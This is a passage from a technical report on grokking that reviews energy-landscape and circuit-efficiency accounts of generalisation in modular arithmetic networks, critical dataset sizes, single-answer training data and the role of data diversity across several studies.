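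| **60%** | 11.6 | 8.5 | 15.2 |
| **20%** | 1.4 | 6.6 | 10.2 |

In the complete table, every answer occurs exactly once with 5 as the first number, so the last neuron has no energy. When 80% of the pairs are missing, only about 25 of the 127 answers occur with 5 as the first number. The first number then helps predict the answer within the training set, but not for the held-out pairs, where the answers that occur with 5 are exactly those missing from the training set's pairs with 5.

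For large M, the wave's energy is about p²M/4 and the one-number neuron's is about p(1 − p)M/2, so the wave's energy is higher only if the training set contains more than two thirds of the table. But the slope argument shows that the wave's peak persists until that fraction falls to a small multiple of log(M)/M. Over the wide range in between, the structured solution can be a stable optimum without being the best one.

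Tian found both kinds of solution in this range. With M = 127 and 3,225 training pairs, or 20% of the table, the outcome depended on the learning rate of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. At learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the neurons reached Fourier features with low energy, but at 0.005 they reached features that had much higher energy and did not generalise. In further runs with 1,024 neurons, using 15 random starts for each of M = 23, 71 and 127, smaller learning rates again made generalisation more likely near the boundary.

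Tian's explanation is that small steps keep a neuron inside the basin of a wave, whereas large steps can carry it out to a region of higher energy. The energies fit this explanation, but the experiment did not trace individual neurons between basins. A larger learning rate also changes how the output layer learns, which might matter as well.

The same reasoning limits another of Tian's claims, that with scarce data the weights will move to higher-energy solutions if training lasts long enough. Smooth gradient ascent cannot leave a local maximum, however long it continues. Moving the weights away requires finite steps, noise or interactions between neurons.

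Energy alone also does not determine which solution neurons reach. For M = 71 with 40% of the pairs, the formula gives an energy of about 3.0 for a wave and 8.5 for a one-number neuron, yet the network with 2,048 neurons generalised in this setting. Comparing these energies does not show that the one-number neuron is at a local maximum, or that random starting weights often lead there.

### The critical dataset size

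Researchers found a threshold in the amount of data before the energy account existed. In 2022, *Towards Understanding Grokking*, by Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, explained the threshold with a small model of ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9. The model assigns each number a position, adds the positions of the two inputs, and passes the sum to a decoder that produces the answer. Suppose the training set contains 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both equal 5. If the model fits both examples and its decoder never gives two different sums of positions the same output, then the positions of 1 and 4 must have the same sum as the positions of 2 and 3.

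Every such coincidence in the training set is one equation for the positions. With enough equations, the only solution is to space the ten numbers evenly along a line, which lets the model add pairs it has never seen. Liu and colleagues calculated that a random training set provides enough equations once it contains about 40% of the 55 possible pairs (counting 1 + 4 and 4 + 1 as one). In their experiments, which had a limit of 10,000 steps, the even spacing also began to appear at about 40%. Above this threshold, training took longer the closer the fraction was to it.

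In this model, the threshold exists because below it the training pairs do not contain enough information to determine the arrangement. But the model always adds the two positions, so part of the rule is built in. A general network must also learn to add them, and it can fit the same pairs without learning this.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, gave an explanation based on weight decay. They use "circuit" for a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into scores, and assume that a memorising and a generalising circuit can exist side by side. With weight decay, training minimises

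cross-entropy + (α/2) · (sum of all squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the decay. Once a network answers every training pair correctly, it can lower the cross-entropy further by scaling up its scores, but larger scores take larger weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Training gradually shifts weight to the more efficient circuit, even if the other one came first.

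A memorising circuit has to store every additional pair, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer for a new pair and needs no extra weight. The memorising circuit is more efficient on very small training sets, but the generalising circuit becomes more efficient above what Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

They tested this with one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, so that those networks could only memorise. For the generalising circuit, they trained networks on large datasets and used ones that got more than 95% of their output from sines and cosines. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while the generalising ones did not. Efficiency varied considerably with the random start for both kinds,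 and the best memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

The efficiency argument also predicted something nobody had tested: a network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on fewer pairs than the critical size, because memorising then incurs a smaller weight-decay penalty. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the complete table until they reached perfect accuracy, then continued training them on small subsets of it. Accuracy on the removed pairs stayed high for the larger subsets and dropped sharply to near zero for the smaller ones, even though the networks saw no new examples that could have overwritten the rule. The drop came at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because α multiplies the penalty on both circuits equally.

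Near the threshold, a network might also end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs (12% to 16% of the table). At least six ended with clearly partial generalisation, including one with 83% accuracy on the held-out pairs. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. This is weaker evidence than ungrokking, because the theory allows a mixture but does not require one, and some of the six might have generalised fully with more training.

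The threshold, the dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, also differs between runs because the random initialisation affects each circuit's efficiency. Varma and colleagues chose sizes slightly above their estimate of the typical threshold, so that the circuits would be evenly matched in at least some runs. Training from scratch with so little data is also extremely slow. In their experience, continuing to train a network that has already learned the rule shows the final outcome much sooner.

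### Efficiency and energy

Tian presents the energy account as a foundation for the efficiency hypothesis. In this account, a smaller training set changes the energy landscape, and the weights move to one of the new landscape's optima. Removing the data that kept the structured peaks in place would therefore cause ungrokking. The strength of weight decay affects how fast neurons climb but not the shape of the energy function, which agrees with the ungrokking results.

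However, the efficiency account compares whole circuits that fit the training set, while the energy account compares single neurons. A one-number neuron can have high energy by itself, but it cannot distinguish between the pairs in its row, and a network needs many such neurons to answer them all. Memorising can therefore be less efficient than learning the rule even when its neurons have more energy. This may be what happened at M = 71 with 40% of the pairs, where the lookup neurons have more energy but the network learned the rule.

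The two accounts also define the critical size differently. For Varma and colleagues, it is where the more efficient of two solutions changes. Theorem 4 concerns whether the structured solution is an optimum at all, and with the energy function the two thresholds are far apart. Ungrokking is also better evidence for the efficiency argument than for Tian's account, because Varma and colleagues used that argument to predict it in advance. Tian explained it afterwards, using a formula derived for nearly random hidden weights, which a network no longer has once it has learned the rule.

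The efficiency argument does not explain why networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though more slowly and less reliably. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also tends towards small weights, but they did not test this.

### How long generalisation takes

Well above the threshold, more data mainly makes generalisation faster. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured this in 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. The configurations combined three widths with four values each of training fraction, learning rate and weight decay. Of the 356 runs that did not diverge, 297 passed 95% accuracy on the held-out pairs within 150,000 steps. For those, the number of steps was roughly proportional to

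(width)^−0.27 · (training fraction)^−2.04 · (learning rate)^−0.50 · (weight decay)^−0.64

Doubling the training fraction thus cut the time to about a quarter, while doubling the width reduced it by only about 17%. The formula accounts for 73% of the variance in the logarithm of the time. The exponent for data was similar in both tasks (−1.95 and −2.12) and for accuracy thresholds from 85% to 99%. The width exponent is less certain because it was estimated from only three widths. Additional weight decay also made less difference when there was more data.

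The formula cannot locate the critical dataset size, because a power law has no threshold and the smallest training fraction was 30%, well above the 12% to 16% at which Varma and colleagues saw partial generalisation. Extrapolated to 4% of the table, the formula predicts that generalisation takes about 60 times as long as at 30% but still happens. Liu and colleagues instead predict that the time grows without limit as the data approaches the critical fraction. The fit also leaves out the 59 runs that had not generalised when training ended, which probably makes the dependence on data look weaker than it is.

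Kataria conjectures that when weight decay is below about 1.0, the memorising solution is stable however long training lasts. Nearly all runs with weight decay of at least 1.0 generalised, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. But some runs did generalise at 0.1, and no run continued beyond 150,000 steps, so the results fit slower learning at low weight decay at least as well as a true boundary near 1.0.

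Width made little difference in these networks, all of which had at least 100,000 weights. In smaller networks, size can determine whether generalisation is delayed. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on half of the table for modular division, with ten random starts for each size. The smallest could not learn the task. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise the training set. The networks consistently memorised first and generalised later only above a certain size. At about this size, fitting an equally large set of random labels became as fast as learning the rule.

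Song and Ye predicted from the trends for primes up to 139 that no network size would show a delay in every run for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tested showed a delay in every run. Half of the table is a more ample training set as M grows, increasing from about 12 times M log M at M = 113 to 19 times at M = 199.

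## What happens when the training data covers only one answer?

The waves remain peaks when the training set is a large enough random sample, but Theorem 5 in Tian's paper covers the case where every training pair has the same answer. According to the theorem, a neuron's best weights then memorise the training pairs, and no other local optimum exists. The claim that narrow data leaves only memorising solutions rests on this result. The claim holds for squaring neurons when one training pair is more frequent than the rest, but it fails in several similar cases, and a wave reappears with as few as two answers.

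### A budget to divide among the pairs

For addition modulo M with the single answer h, the training pairs are (g, h − g), one for each number g. With M = 3 and h = 0, they are (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1). Let p_g be the share of training examples that consist of the pair starting with g. Each number occurs in only one pair as the first number and in only one as the second, so no two pairs share a weight. A neuron's response to a pair depends on a single sum,

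s_g = (weight for g in first place) + (weight for h − g in second place)

and the neuron can change each of these sums without affecting the others. In Tian's proof, the neuron maximises its average activation over the training examples:

F = Σ p_g σ(s_g)

As before, the neuron's weights have a total length of 1, which limits the sums. Producing a sum s_g takes the least squared length, s_g²/2, when it is split equally between its two weights. The squared sums can therefore add up to at most 2. The proof also assumes that no sum is negative and that one pair is strictly more frequent than all the others. The theorem's statement in the main text omits both conditions.

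The neuron thus has a fixed budget of squared sums to divide among the pairs. Giving a small extra amount t to one pair raises F by

½ · p_g · φ(s_g) · t, where φ(x) = σ′(x)/x

The function φ is the rate of return. If φ rises or stays constant as s_g grows, adding budget to a pair that already has some returns at least as much as before, so it is better to concentrate the budget. If φ falls, each addition to a pair returns less than the last, so it is better to spread the budget until p_g φ(s_g) is the same for every pair.

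Tian calls the first outcome focused memorisation. It occurs with power activations such as x², for which φ is constant, and x³, for which φ rises. The whole budget goes to the most frequent pair, so the neuron stores only that pair. The proof starts with two pairs with positive sums, where the more frequent pair has at least as large a sum, and shows that shifting budget towards that pair always raises F, so repeating the shift gives one pair the whole budget.

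Spreading memorisation occurs when φ(x) decreases as x grows. Every pair gets some of the budget, and more frequent pairs get more. For ReLU, φ(x) = 1/x, and the best sums are proportional to the frequencies. Tian also lists SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU), tanh and the sigmoid as activations that lead to spreading memorisation.

Suppose ten training examples for M = 3 contain (0, 0) five times, (1, 2) three times and (2, 1) twice, so their frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table gives F for three ways of dividing the budget.

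| Division of the budget | Sums for (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) | F with x² | F with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All to the most frequent pair** | 1.41, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| **Sums proportional to frequency** | 1.15, 0.69, 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| **Equal sums** | 0.82, 0.82, 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The squaring neuron does best with the first division and the ReLU neuron with the second, as the theorem predicts.

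### Where the theorem stops working

The checks in this part are not in Tian's paper, but they follow from its definitions by direct calculation.

If every training example has the answer h, the energy function of Theorem 1 is zero for every neuron, so no feature is better than any other. This happens because the function uses the centred label table. The column for h contains only 1s, and subtracting its average leaves only 0s. The proof avoids this by leaving the labels uncentred, so it describes a different training objective. Tian's loss is also centred, so it measures only how outputs and labels vary between training pairs. With a single answer the labels don't vary, and any network that gives the same output for every training pair has zero loss.

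Without centring, the data is still trivial to fit, because one squaring neuron can fit the whole training set perfectly. If the neuron's 2M weights are all equal, its activation is 2/M on every possible input, and an output weight of M/2 turns this into a score of exactly 1 for answer h. It also answers h for every held-out pair, which is always wrong. The network fails on unseen cases just as a lookup table does, but it has learned only that the answer is always h and has not stored any pairs.

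The assumption that one pair is the most frequent also matters, because memorisation is no longer the only optimum when all pairs are equally frequent. Experiments on modular arithmetic usually include each training pair once, so all frequencies are equal. For a squaring neuron, F is then the sum of the squared sums divided by M, which is 2/M however the neuron divides its budget. A stored pair, the constant neuron and a wave are therefore all maxima. With M = 5 and target 0, the single-frequency neuron from the earlier comparison reaches F = 0.4, the same as a neuron that stores (1, 4). The neuron ends up at whichever of these patterns is closest to its random starting weights.

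For a ReLU neuron with equal frequencies, the single best division makes all the weights equal. The neuron then responds identically to all M² inputs, so it doesn't store particular pairs. The ReLU neuron doesn't store them with the unequal frequencies in the example above either. Its response to the held-out pair (0, 2) is 0.92, higher than its responses of 0.69 and 0.46 to the training pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1). This is because the weights reflect how often each number occurs in each position, and 0 is common in both.

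ReLU neurons raise another problem. The proof excludes negative sums, but with random starting weights about half of the sums are negative. The neuron outputs zero on those pairs and receives no gradient from them, and their weights shrink towards zero because the weight vector is kept at length 1. Under smooth gradient ascent, the neuron therefore ends up with its weight spread only over the pairs that activated it at the start. This endpoint is not a local maximum, since a small change to the weights could make the other pairs active again, but gradient ascent does not make that change.

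Finally, the claim that there are no other local optima is false for x³. If the neuron stores (2, 1), the rarest pair in the example, F is 0.57, compared with 1.41 for storing (0, 0). Moving a small amount of budget to (0, 0) still lowers F, because a cubing neuron produces almost no output from a small sum. F keeps falling until about 14% of the budget has moved. Storing any one of the three pairs is therefore a separate local maximum. The proof misses two of these maxima because it covers only cases in which the more frequent pair already has the larger sum. The error barely affects the theorem's main point, since all three maxima memorise. However, cubing neurons with different starting weights can store different pairs, whereas the theorem says they all store the same one.

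### Two answers bring back one wave

Now let the training set contain all M pairs with answer h₁ and all M pairs with answer h₂. The centred label table is no longer zero, so the original energy function applies.

Let u and v be a squaring neuron's weights for the first and second number. P_h is an M × M table with a 1 in every cell whose two numbers add up to h, and 0 elsewhere. The neuron's total activation over the pairs with answer h is 1 + 2uᵀP_h v. The 1 is the same for both answers, so it drops out, and the energy is

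E = (uᵀ(P_h₁ − P_h₂)v)²

Each frequency contributes separately to the expression in brackets. A wave of frequency k has a maximum energy of sin²(πkd/M), where d is the difference between the two answers. This is a quarter of the squared singular value of P_h₁ − P_h₂ at that frequency. For M = 5 and neighbouring answers such as 0 and 1, the squared singular values are 1.38 at frequency 1 and 3.62 at frequency 2, so the maximum energies are 0.35 and 0.90. A neuron that stores one training pair has an energy of 0.25.

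Every frequency is a peak in the complete table, but with two answers only the frequency with the highest energy is. There is only one distinction to make, so a neuron can always increase its energy by moving weight to the frequency that makes it best. At frequency 2, the answers 0 and 1 are 144 degrees apart on the circle, compared with 72 degrees at frequency 1.

The single peak depends on d and M having no common factor. With M = 9 and the answers 0 and 3, frequencies 1, 2 and 4 have the same energy, and so do suitable mixtures of them. In large tables, the top frequencies nearly tie even when M is prime. For M = 71 and neighbouring answers, the best frequency has an energy of 0.9995 and the next one 0.9956. Gradient ascent would take a long time to separate them, so a neuron would probably still be a mixture of several high frequencies when training stopped. The wave's advantage over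 storage also shrinks, to about four times the energy of a stored pair at M = 71, compared with 36 times in the complete table.

The surviving wave contains more information than the network needs for its two answers. With M = 5 and the answers 0 and 1, all neurons at the peak have the same combined phase, up to a reversal of sign. The average response of many such neurons with the same sign depends only on the sum of the two inputs. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, it is −0.95, 0.95, −0.59, 0 and 0.59 for sums 0 to 4. The values are all different, although sums 2, 3 and 4 never occurred in training. A new output layer could in principle use these five values to add any two numbers.

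### How many answers are enough?

The same calculation works for larger sets of answers. The next table gives energies for M = 5 with squaring neurons when the training set contains all five pairs for each answer it covers.

| Answers in the training set | Wave of frequency 1 | Wave of frequency 2 | Neuron storing one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **0, 1** | 0.35 (not a peak) | 0.90 | 0.25 |
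| **0, 1, 2** | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0.33 |
| **0, 1, 2, 4** | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.38 |
| **All five** | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.40 |

With three answers, both frequencies are peaks again. Larger tables need more than three answers for every frequency to be a peak. For M = 71, three neighbouring answers make only two of the 35 frequencies peaks. One puts neighbouring answers closest to half a turn apart, and the other puts them closest to a quarter turn apart. When the training set has three or more answers but not all of them, the calculation does not rule out additional peaks at mixtures of frequencies.

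Removing one answer has little effect. For any odd M, every frequency remains a peak with its full energy of M/4. The only change is that the neuron's combined phase is no longer free, because the wave now has to cross zero at the missing answer. On the energy account, for example, the training set from the start of the report that lacks every cell with answer 3 is almost as good a source of wave features as the complete table.

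In these calculations, structure disappears only when the training data covers a single answer. The calculations assume that the training set contains every pair for each answer it covers. If some of those pairs are missing, stored pairs gain energy for the same reason they do in random samples.

### Unseen answers have no names

A network can have good features and still fail on answers missing from its training data. The labels in these tasks are arbitrary symbols, so even if the features place a pair correctly on the circle, the output layer has no information about which symbol belongs there.

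In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study the solutions with the smallest total squared weights among those that fit the training cells by a fixed margin. They prove that when the answers are renamed, reordering the rows of the output layer turns each of these solutions into an equally small one for the renamed task. They also scrambled the names of the inputs and answers in addition modulo 97. All 30 runs memorised first and then generalised, with a median held-out accuracy of 100%.

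If two answers are both missing from the training set, swapping their names does not change the training set. A training method that treats the output units alike therefore cannot learn which unit belongs to which answer. With k missing answers, the average accuracy on their pairs can be at most 1/k. Training on a single answer leaves M − 1 answers missing, which limits accuracy on held-out pairs to 25% for M = 5 and about 1% for M = 97. This limit applies even if every hidden neuron is a perfect wave, so poor held-out accuracy after training on one answer is not evidence that the features memorise.

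If only one answer is missing from the training data, gradient descent is unlikely to produce a network that works it out by elimination, although this is possible in principle because only one name is left over. The missing answer is wrong for every training pair, so training pushes its score down on all of them.

Gu and colleagues also prove that, for addition, when a model trains on any fixed fraction of the table, even the worst of the smallest-weight solutions approaches perfect accuracy on the held-out cells as M grows. The same is true of every family of groups in which the order of the inputs does not matter. But the proof applies only when the training cells are chosen uniformly at random. In a large table, such a choice includes every answer many times, so the result does not cover training sets that leave out whole answers.

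### The nearest experiments

There seems to be no published experiment that trains a network only on the pairs that give one answer in modular arithmetic, or that removes whole answers from the table. Tian's experiments that vary the amount of data use random subsets. The closest studies either leave out something else or use a different task.

Xu connects the distinction between focused and spreading memorisation to an experiment. Xu recorded the last 20 updates of the hidden weights and measured the ratio of the strength of their second most important direction to that of their third. With squaring neurons, this ratio rose sharply to about 300 around epoch 174 in all 15 runs with weight decay. It stayed near 1.3 in the runs without weight decay. With ReLU neurons, the ratio did not rise sharply in any of the 15 runs, although these networks also generalised, reaching 99% held-out accuracy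 at a median of epoch 530. Xu suggests that squaring neurons collapse onto sharp peaks and ReLU neurons stay spread out, as in Theorem 5.

The comparison shows that the activation function changes how the hidden weights move late in training, but it does not test the theorem. Xu trained on 40% of the table, which covers every answer, and these networks had learned the rule. Also, for squaring neurons, Theorem 5 predicts a sharp peak only if one pair is more frequent than the others, and each pair occurred once in Xu's data.

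Yongding Tian and colleagues found that their networks failed to generalise when mirror-image pairs stayed together, although no answer was missing. For M = 97, each answer has 48 mirror pairs and one cell that is its own mirror image, so a random half of the mirror pairs still covers every answer well. Grokking gradually returned as they reduced the share of mirror pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%, compared with around 50% in a random split. Their explanation is that a mirror image adds little information to a pair, so a training set full of mirror images effectively contains less data.

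They also looked for waves in the networks that failed to generalise. Some frequencies were stronger than others, but the pattern was much weaker than in a network that had grokked. A network can therefore have partial wave structure and still have poor held-out accuracy, as we might expect from the two-answer calculation. The cause must be different here, because the output layer was trained on every answer.

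*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) also studies modular addition with a systematic gap in the training data. Its training set lacks a square block of the addition table, 16 numbers wide and containing about 8% of all cells. Each answer has nearly 60 pairs in the full table, and at most 16 of them fall inside the block, so every answer still appears in the training data.

*Grokking Explained* (2025) reports the closest match to a missing answer, in experiments on synthetic data where each class consisted of several equally distant subclasses. When the training set lacked one subclass completely, test performance plateaued at a mediocre level. When it contained just 1% of that subclass's examples, the models generalised well, but late. According to the paper, the network fitted these few examples early on, but they improved test results only after weight decay had made its internal representation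 sparser.

This result fits the idea that coverage matters more than quantity, since a handful of examples changed the outcome. But it does not show whether the examples changed the features that the hidden layer learned or only how the output layer classified a region that previously had no training examples. The subclasses also have no group structure, so the results on waves do not apply to them.

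Two studies withheld certain numbers or digits from the inputs of ordinary arithmetic problems. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained language models on problems whose inputs contained no zeros, so the models saw zero only in the ones place of answers. The models ranged from a small transformer to networks the size of GPT-2, some of which had first trained on web text. Over 50,000 training steps, their accuracy on zero-free problems levelled off at a high value, while their accuracy on problems containing zero did not improve. Learning to write zero in answers did not help the models use it as an input.

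*Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks* (2019) reports a more mixed result with images of two numbers. The network added correctly when the training set lacked every sum involving one particular number, whichever it was, but its accuracy collapsed when the whole range from 60 to 69 was missing. A likely reason is that an image of 66 shares digits with images of 65 and 76, so the network can recognise 66 without training on it, but removing 60 to 69 removes every example of a 6 in the tens place. In modular addition, the numbers are unrelated symbols, so a network has no similar way to recognise a number missing from its training data.

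An experimenter could test Theorem 5 directly by training small networks on all the pairs for one answer, then for two, three and so on, and examining the hidden weights. To separate the features from the naming problem, the experimenter could freeze the hidden layer and train a new output layer on a few labelled pairs for every answer. If the two-answer calculation is right, a squaring network trained on two answers should do much better on the remaining pairs than a network with random hidden weights. A network trained on one answer with the centred loss should show no such advantage.

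## Does the spread of examples matter when their number is held fixed?

When the number of examples is fixed, more varied examples usually help a network reach the structured solution. No study seems to have tested this by removing every example with a particular answer from the addition table, so the evidence comes from other tasks, such as recalling facts, parsing sentences and fitting linear functions. But generators of 3D shapes copied their training data more when it was more varied, and networks learn long modular sums far better from a skewed training set than from a representative one.

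### Facts in one context or in many

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 100 artificial facts. Each fact is a pair of symbols, a source and a target, inside a sequence of 50 symbols. The other 48 symbols are background, which stands in for the ordinary text around a fact. Ten templates set the statistics of the background and the positions of the source and the target.

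The experiment pairs 100 facts with ten templates and varies how many of the 1,000 possible combinations the training set contains. Each fact appears in one to nine templates. Every run lasts 30,000 steps of 64 sequences, so each fact appears about 19,200 times regardless of how many templates it has. Those appearances are split among the fact's templates, so a fact with nine templates appears about 2,100 times in each. *Internalized Experience* (2026) describes the same trade-off for networks that learn task rules from recorded actions, where more distinct examples mean fewer repetitions of each if the amount of training is fixed.

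To test recall, Behnia and colleagues gave the network the first half of a sequence, including the source, and had it generate the second half. Every network eventually recalled each fact in the templates where that fact had appeared during training. In unseen templates, recall depended on how the templates differed from each other.

| What differs between templates | Recall with one or two templates per fact | Recall with nine templates per fact |
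|---|---|---|
| **Background only** | Succeeds after a slight delay | Succeeds, but more slowly |
| **Positions only** | Largely fails | Succeeds with little delay |
| **Both** | Largely fails | Succeeds, but more slowly |

A likely reason for the failures is that two solutions fit the training data equally well when each fact has only one template. Suppose symbol A is always at position 3 and its partner B at position 40. The network can store this as a single association, or it can learn separately that A goes with B and that a source at position 3 has its target at position 40. Only the second solution works when A appears at position 7. If A appears in several templates during training, the first solution needs a separate entry for each template.

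After about 3,000 training steps, networks with intermediate diversity had the best recall in unseen templates. By 16,000 steps, the high-diversity networks recalled facts at least as well, but those with the lowest diversity had made no significant progress unless all templates used the same positions. These low-diversity networks had nearly perfect recall in familiar templates, so they had memorised. The high-diversity networks had at first done poorly in familiar templates too, which suggests that they were just slower to learn.

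A ten-layer network learned faster than a one-layer network, but both failed to recall facts at the lowest diversity, so capacity was not the obstacle. Behnia and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation because, they argue, generalising solutions remain optima at every level of diversity.

Low diversity also did some damage where recall succeeded. When the templates had different backgrounds and each fact appeared in only one or two templates, long training made the network's background predictions drift from the true statistics in unseen combinations.

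### New kinds of phrase against more of the same

In these runs the number of distinct combinations grew along with the diversity, so the network may simply have needed more distinct examples. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) separate diversity from number more clearly in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. They trained transformers to translate English sentences into logical formulas. In the training set, noun phrases with a preposition, such as "the cake on the plate", occur only as objects. The test uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned."

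Test accuracy was 2.1% with the original sentences. Moisio and colleagues then enlarged the training set by 60%, using the same sentence structures with different words. Accuracy after this change was 1.7%, so more examples of the same kind made essentially no difference.

Adding another kind of noun phrase to the training set, such as "a man painting the spaceship", did help in a separate comparison where accuracy started at 0%. The table shows how the effect varied with where these phrases appeared and whether they had their own logical form or the same form as phrases with a preposition.

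| Position of the added phrases | Own logical form | Same form as prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|
| **Subjects and objects** | 32.0% | 83.8% |
| **Subjects only** | 0.2% | 81.8% |

None of these training sets contains a phrase with a preposition in a subject. But in the right-hand column, the network can treat "painting" as another preposition, so it has in effect already been trained on the tested structure. The left-hand column is the real test, and there the added phrases help only if they also appear as objects, alongside phrases with a preposition. The training data then shows that the two kinds of phrase are interchangeable as objects, and the network can generalise this to subjects. The 32% is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.6 percentage points.

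*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar contrast for networks that learn to apply several operations in sequence. On a uniform benchmark, the networks learned the training combinations, but their accuracy on unseen combinations stayed at 0% throughout training. On a more diverse benchmark, accuracy on unseen combinations rose as well. It was higher when the training and test combinations shared more equivalences, so variety seems to help most when it connects the training combinations to the test combinations.

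### Single facts and chains of facts

Networks also have trouble combining facts when a familiar item appears in an unfamiliar role. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on two kinds of statement. Atomic facts are single links, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". Inferred facts chain two links, as in "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The actual data were random links between made-up entities, 20 for each entity. They trained the network on all the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones, then tested it on the held-out inferred facts.

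The ratio of inferred to atomic facts in the training set strongly affected how soon the network generalised. With 2,000 entities and a ratio of 7.2, the network fitted its training set in about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on held-out inferred facts had not exceeded 9.2% by then. That accuracy took about 50 times as long to approach 100%. With a ratio of 18, it reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting the training set, so there was no grokking delay.

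Raising the ratio also enlarges the training set. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues kept the ratio at 9 and varied the number of entities, which changes the amount of data but not its composition. The number of passes over the data between fitting and generalising stayed about the same. They conclude that the distribution of the data is the critical factor, not its size.

Their explanation is the efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues, with the number of stored facts as a rough measure of efficiency. Suppose there are A atomic facts and r inferred facts for each atomic one. A lookup table has to store all of them, which is A(1 + r) facts. A network that chains facts stores at most 2A, because it needs one copy of the atomic facts in its earlier layers for the first link and another in its later layers for the second. The lookup table therefore stores at least (1 + r)/2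 times as many facts, which is 4.1 times as many when r is 7.2 and 9.5 times as many when r is 18. This factor doesn't depend on A, so adding entities without changing r makes no difference.

This result is compatible with a critical dataset size, because the ratio in these experiments reflects the fraction of possible inferred facts that the training set contains. Wang and colleagues set aside 5% of the atomic facts, so each remaining one has about 19 possible continuations. A ratio of 18 therefore corresponds to about 95% of the possible inferred facts, and a ratio of 7.2 to about 38%. Adding entities at a fixed ratio increases both the number of possible facts and the size of the training set, so the fraction stays about the same. In a task of fixed size, such as addition modulo 113, more examples always mean a larger fraction. The experiment does show that the number of examples is informative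 mainly in relation to the size of the task.

The atomic facts that Wang and colleagues set aside appeared in training only on their own, not in chains. The network never learned to chain them at any ratio, even after two million steps. According to their analysis, the network's later layers contain only facts that occurred as a second link during training. More chains made of other facts cannot add the missing facts to those layers. In a different task, comparing the attributes of two entities, the same kind of transformer did generalise to facts it had seen only in isolation.

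Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, applied the idea to real facts. Their question set, based on Wikipedia, had only about 0.5 inferred facts per atomic fact. They estimated that slow generalisation requires a ratio of at least about 3.6, although the exact minimum depends on the network. To exceed it, they used a language model to write additional facts. A transformer with 124 million weights then answered almost all of the comparison questions correctly. Even false synthetic facts could help, presumably because they still form chains.

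They also derive a limit on the ratio. If links are random and each entity has b facts on average, then each fact has about b continuations, so the ratio for two-link chains cannot exceed b. A ratio of 3.6 therefore requires more than 3.6 facts per entity, however many entities there are. Even a huge collection of facts can have too few chains for a network to learn chaining if it has few facts per entity. But their method adds facts as well as raising the ratio, so its success may not be due to the ratio alone.

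A later study, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), likewise found that a network trained on enough atomic and inferred facts can learn to chain them without a long delay. It also found that a network that has grokked does not necessarily chain facts, so a late rise in test accuracy does not show which mechanism the network uses.

### Why many similar tasks are not enough

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the number of training tasks separately from their similarity. They studied in-context learning, in which a network solves a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Each task is a hidden list w of ten numbers, and the answer to an input x, also a list of ten numbers, is w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀. The network reads up to 50 inputs, with the answers to all but the last, and has to predict the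 missing answer.

If w has length 1, it is a direction in ten-dimensional space, and all possible tasks form a sphere. The training tasks come from a cap of this sphere. The cap contains every direction within a certain angle of a fixed direction v. At 15 degrees all the tasks are similar, and at 180 degrees the cap is the whole sphere. Goddard and colleagues trained a separate ten-layer transformer at each of 12 angles, each for 58,000 steps.

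Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost directly opposite v. With noisy answers, the threshold was about 135 degrees. It stayed near 120 degrees when the experimenters varied the number of dimensions or used only two or three layers.

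In ten dimensions, a 120-degree cap contains about 94% of the sphere's surface, so the network has to generalise only to the remaining 6%. A 105-degree cap contains 78%, which was not enough for the network to perform equally well everywhere. In three dimensions, a 120-degree cap contains only 75%, but the transition still occurred at about the same angle, so it does not seem to depend simply on the share of tasks covered.

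In a further 480 runs, Goddard and colleagues combined the 12 angles with ten numbers of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. With few tasks, the networks performed well only on the training tasks, which is in-weights learning. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they solved new tasks, but only inside the cap. They solved tasks everywhere only if the training tasks were both numerous and widely spread.

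More tasks from a narrow cap do not help because the same shortcut nearly solves all of them. Within 15 degrees of v, a network that ignores its examples and always answers as if w were v has an average squared error of at most 2 − 2 cos 15°, or about 0.07, so using the examples would correct only a small error. On the task opposite v, the same strategy has an error of 4. In a run with a 45-degree cap, the network first used only the part of each input that lies along v, and took the other directions into account later.

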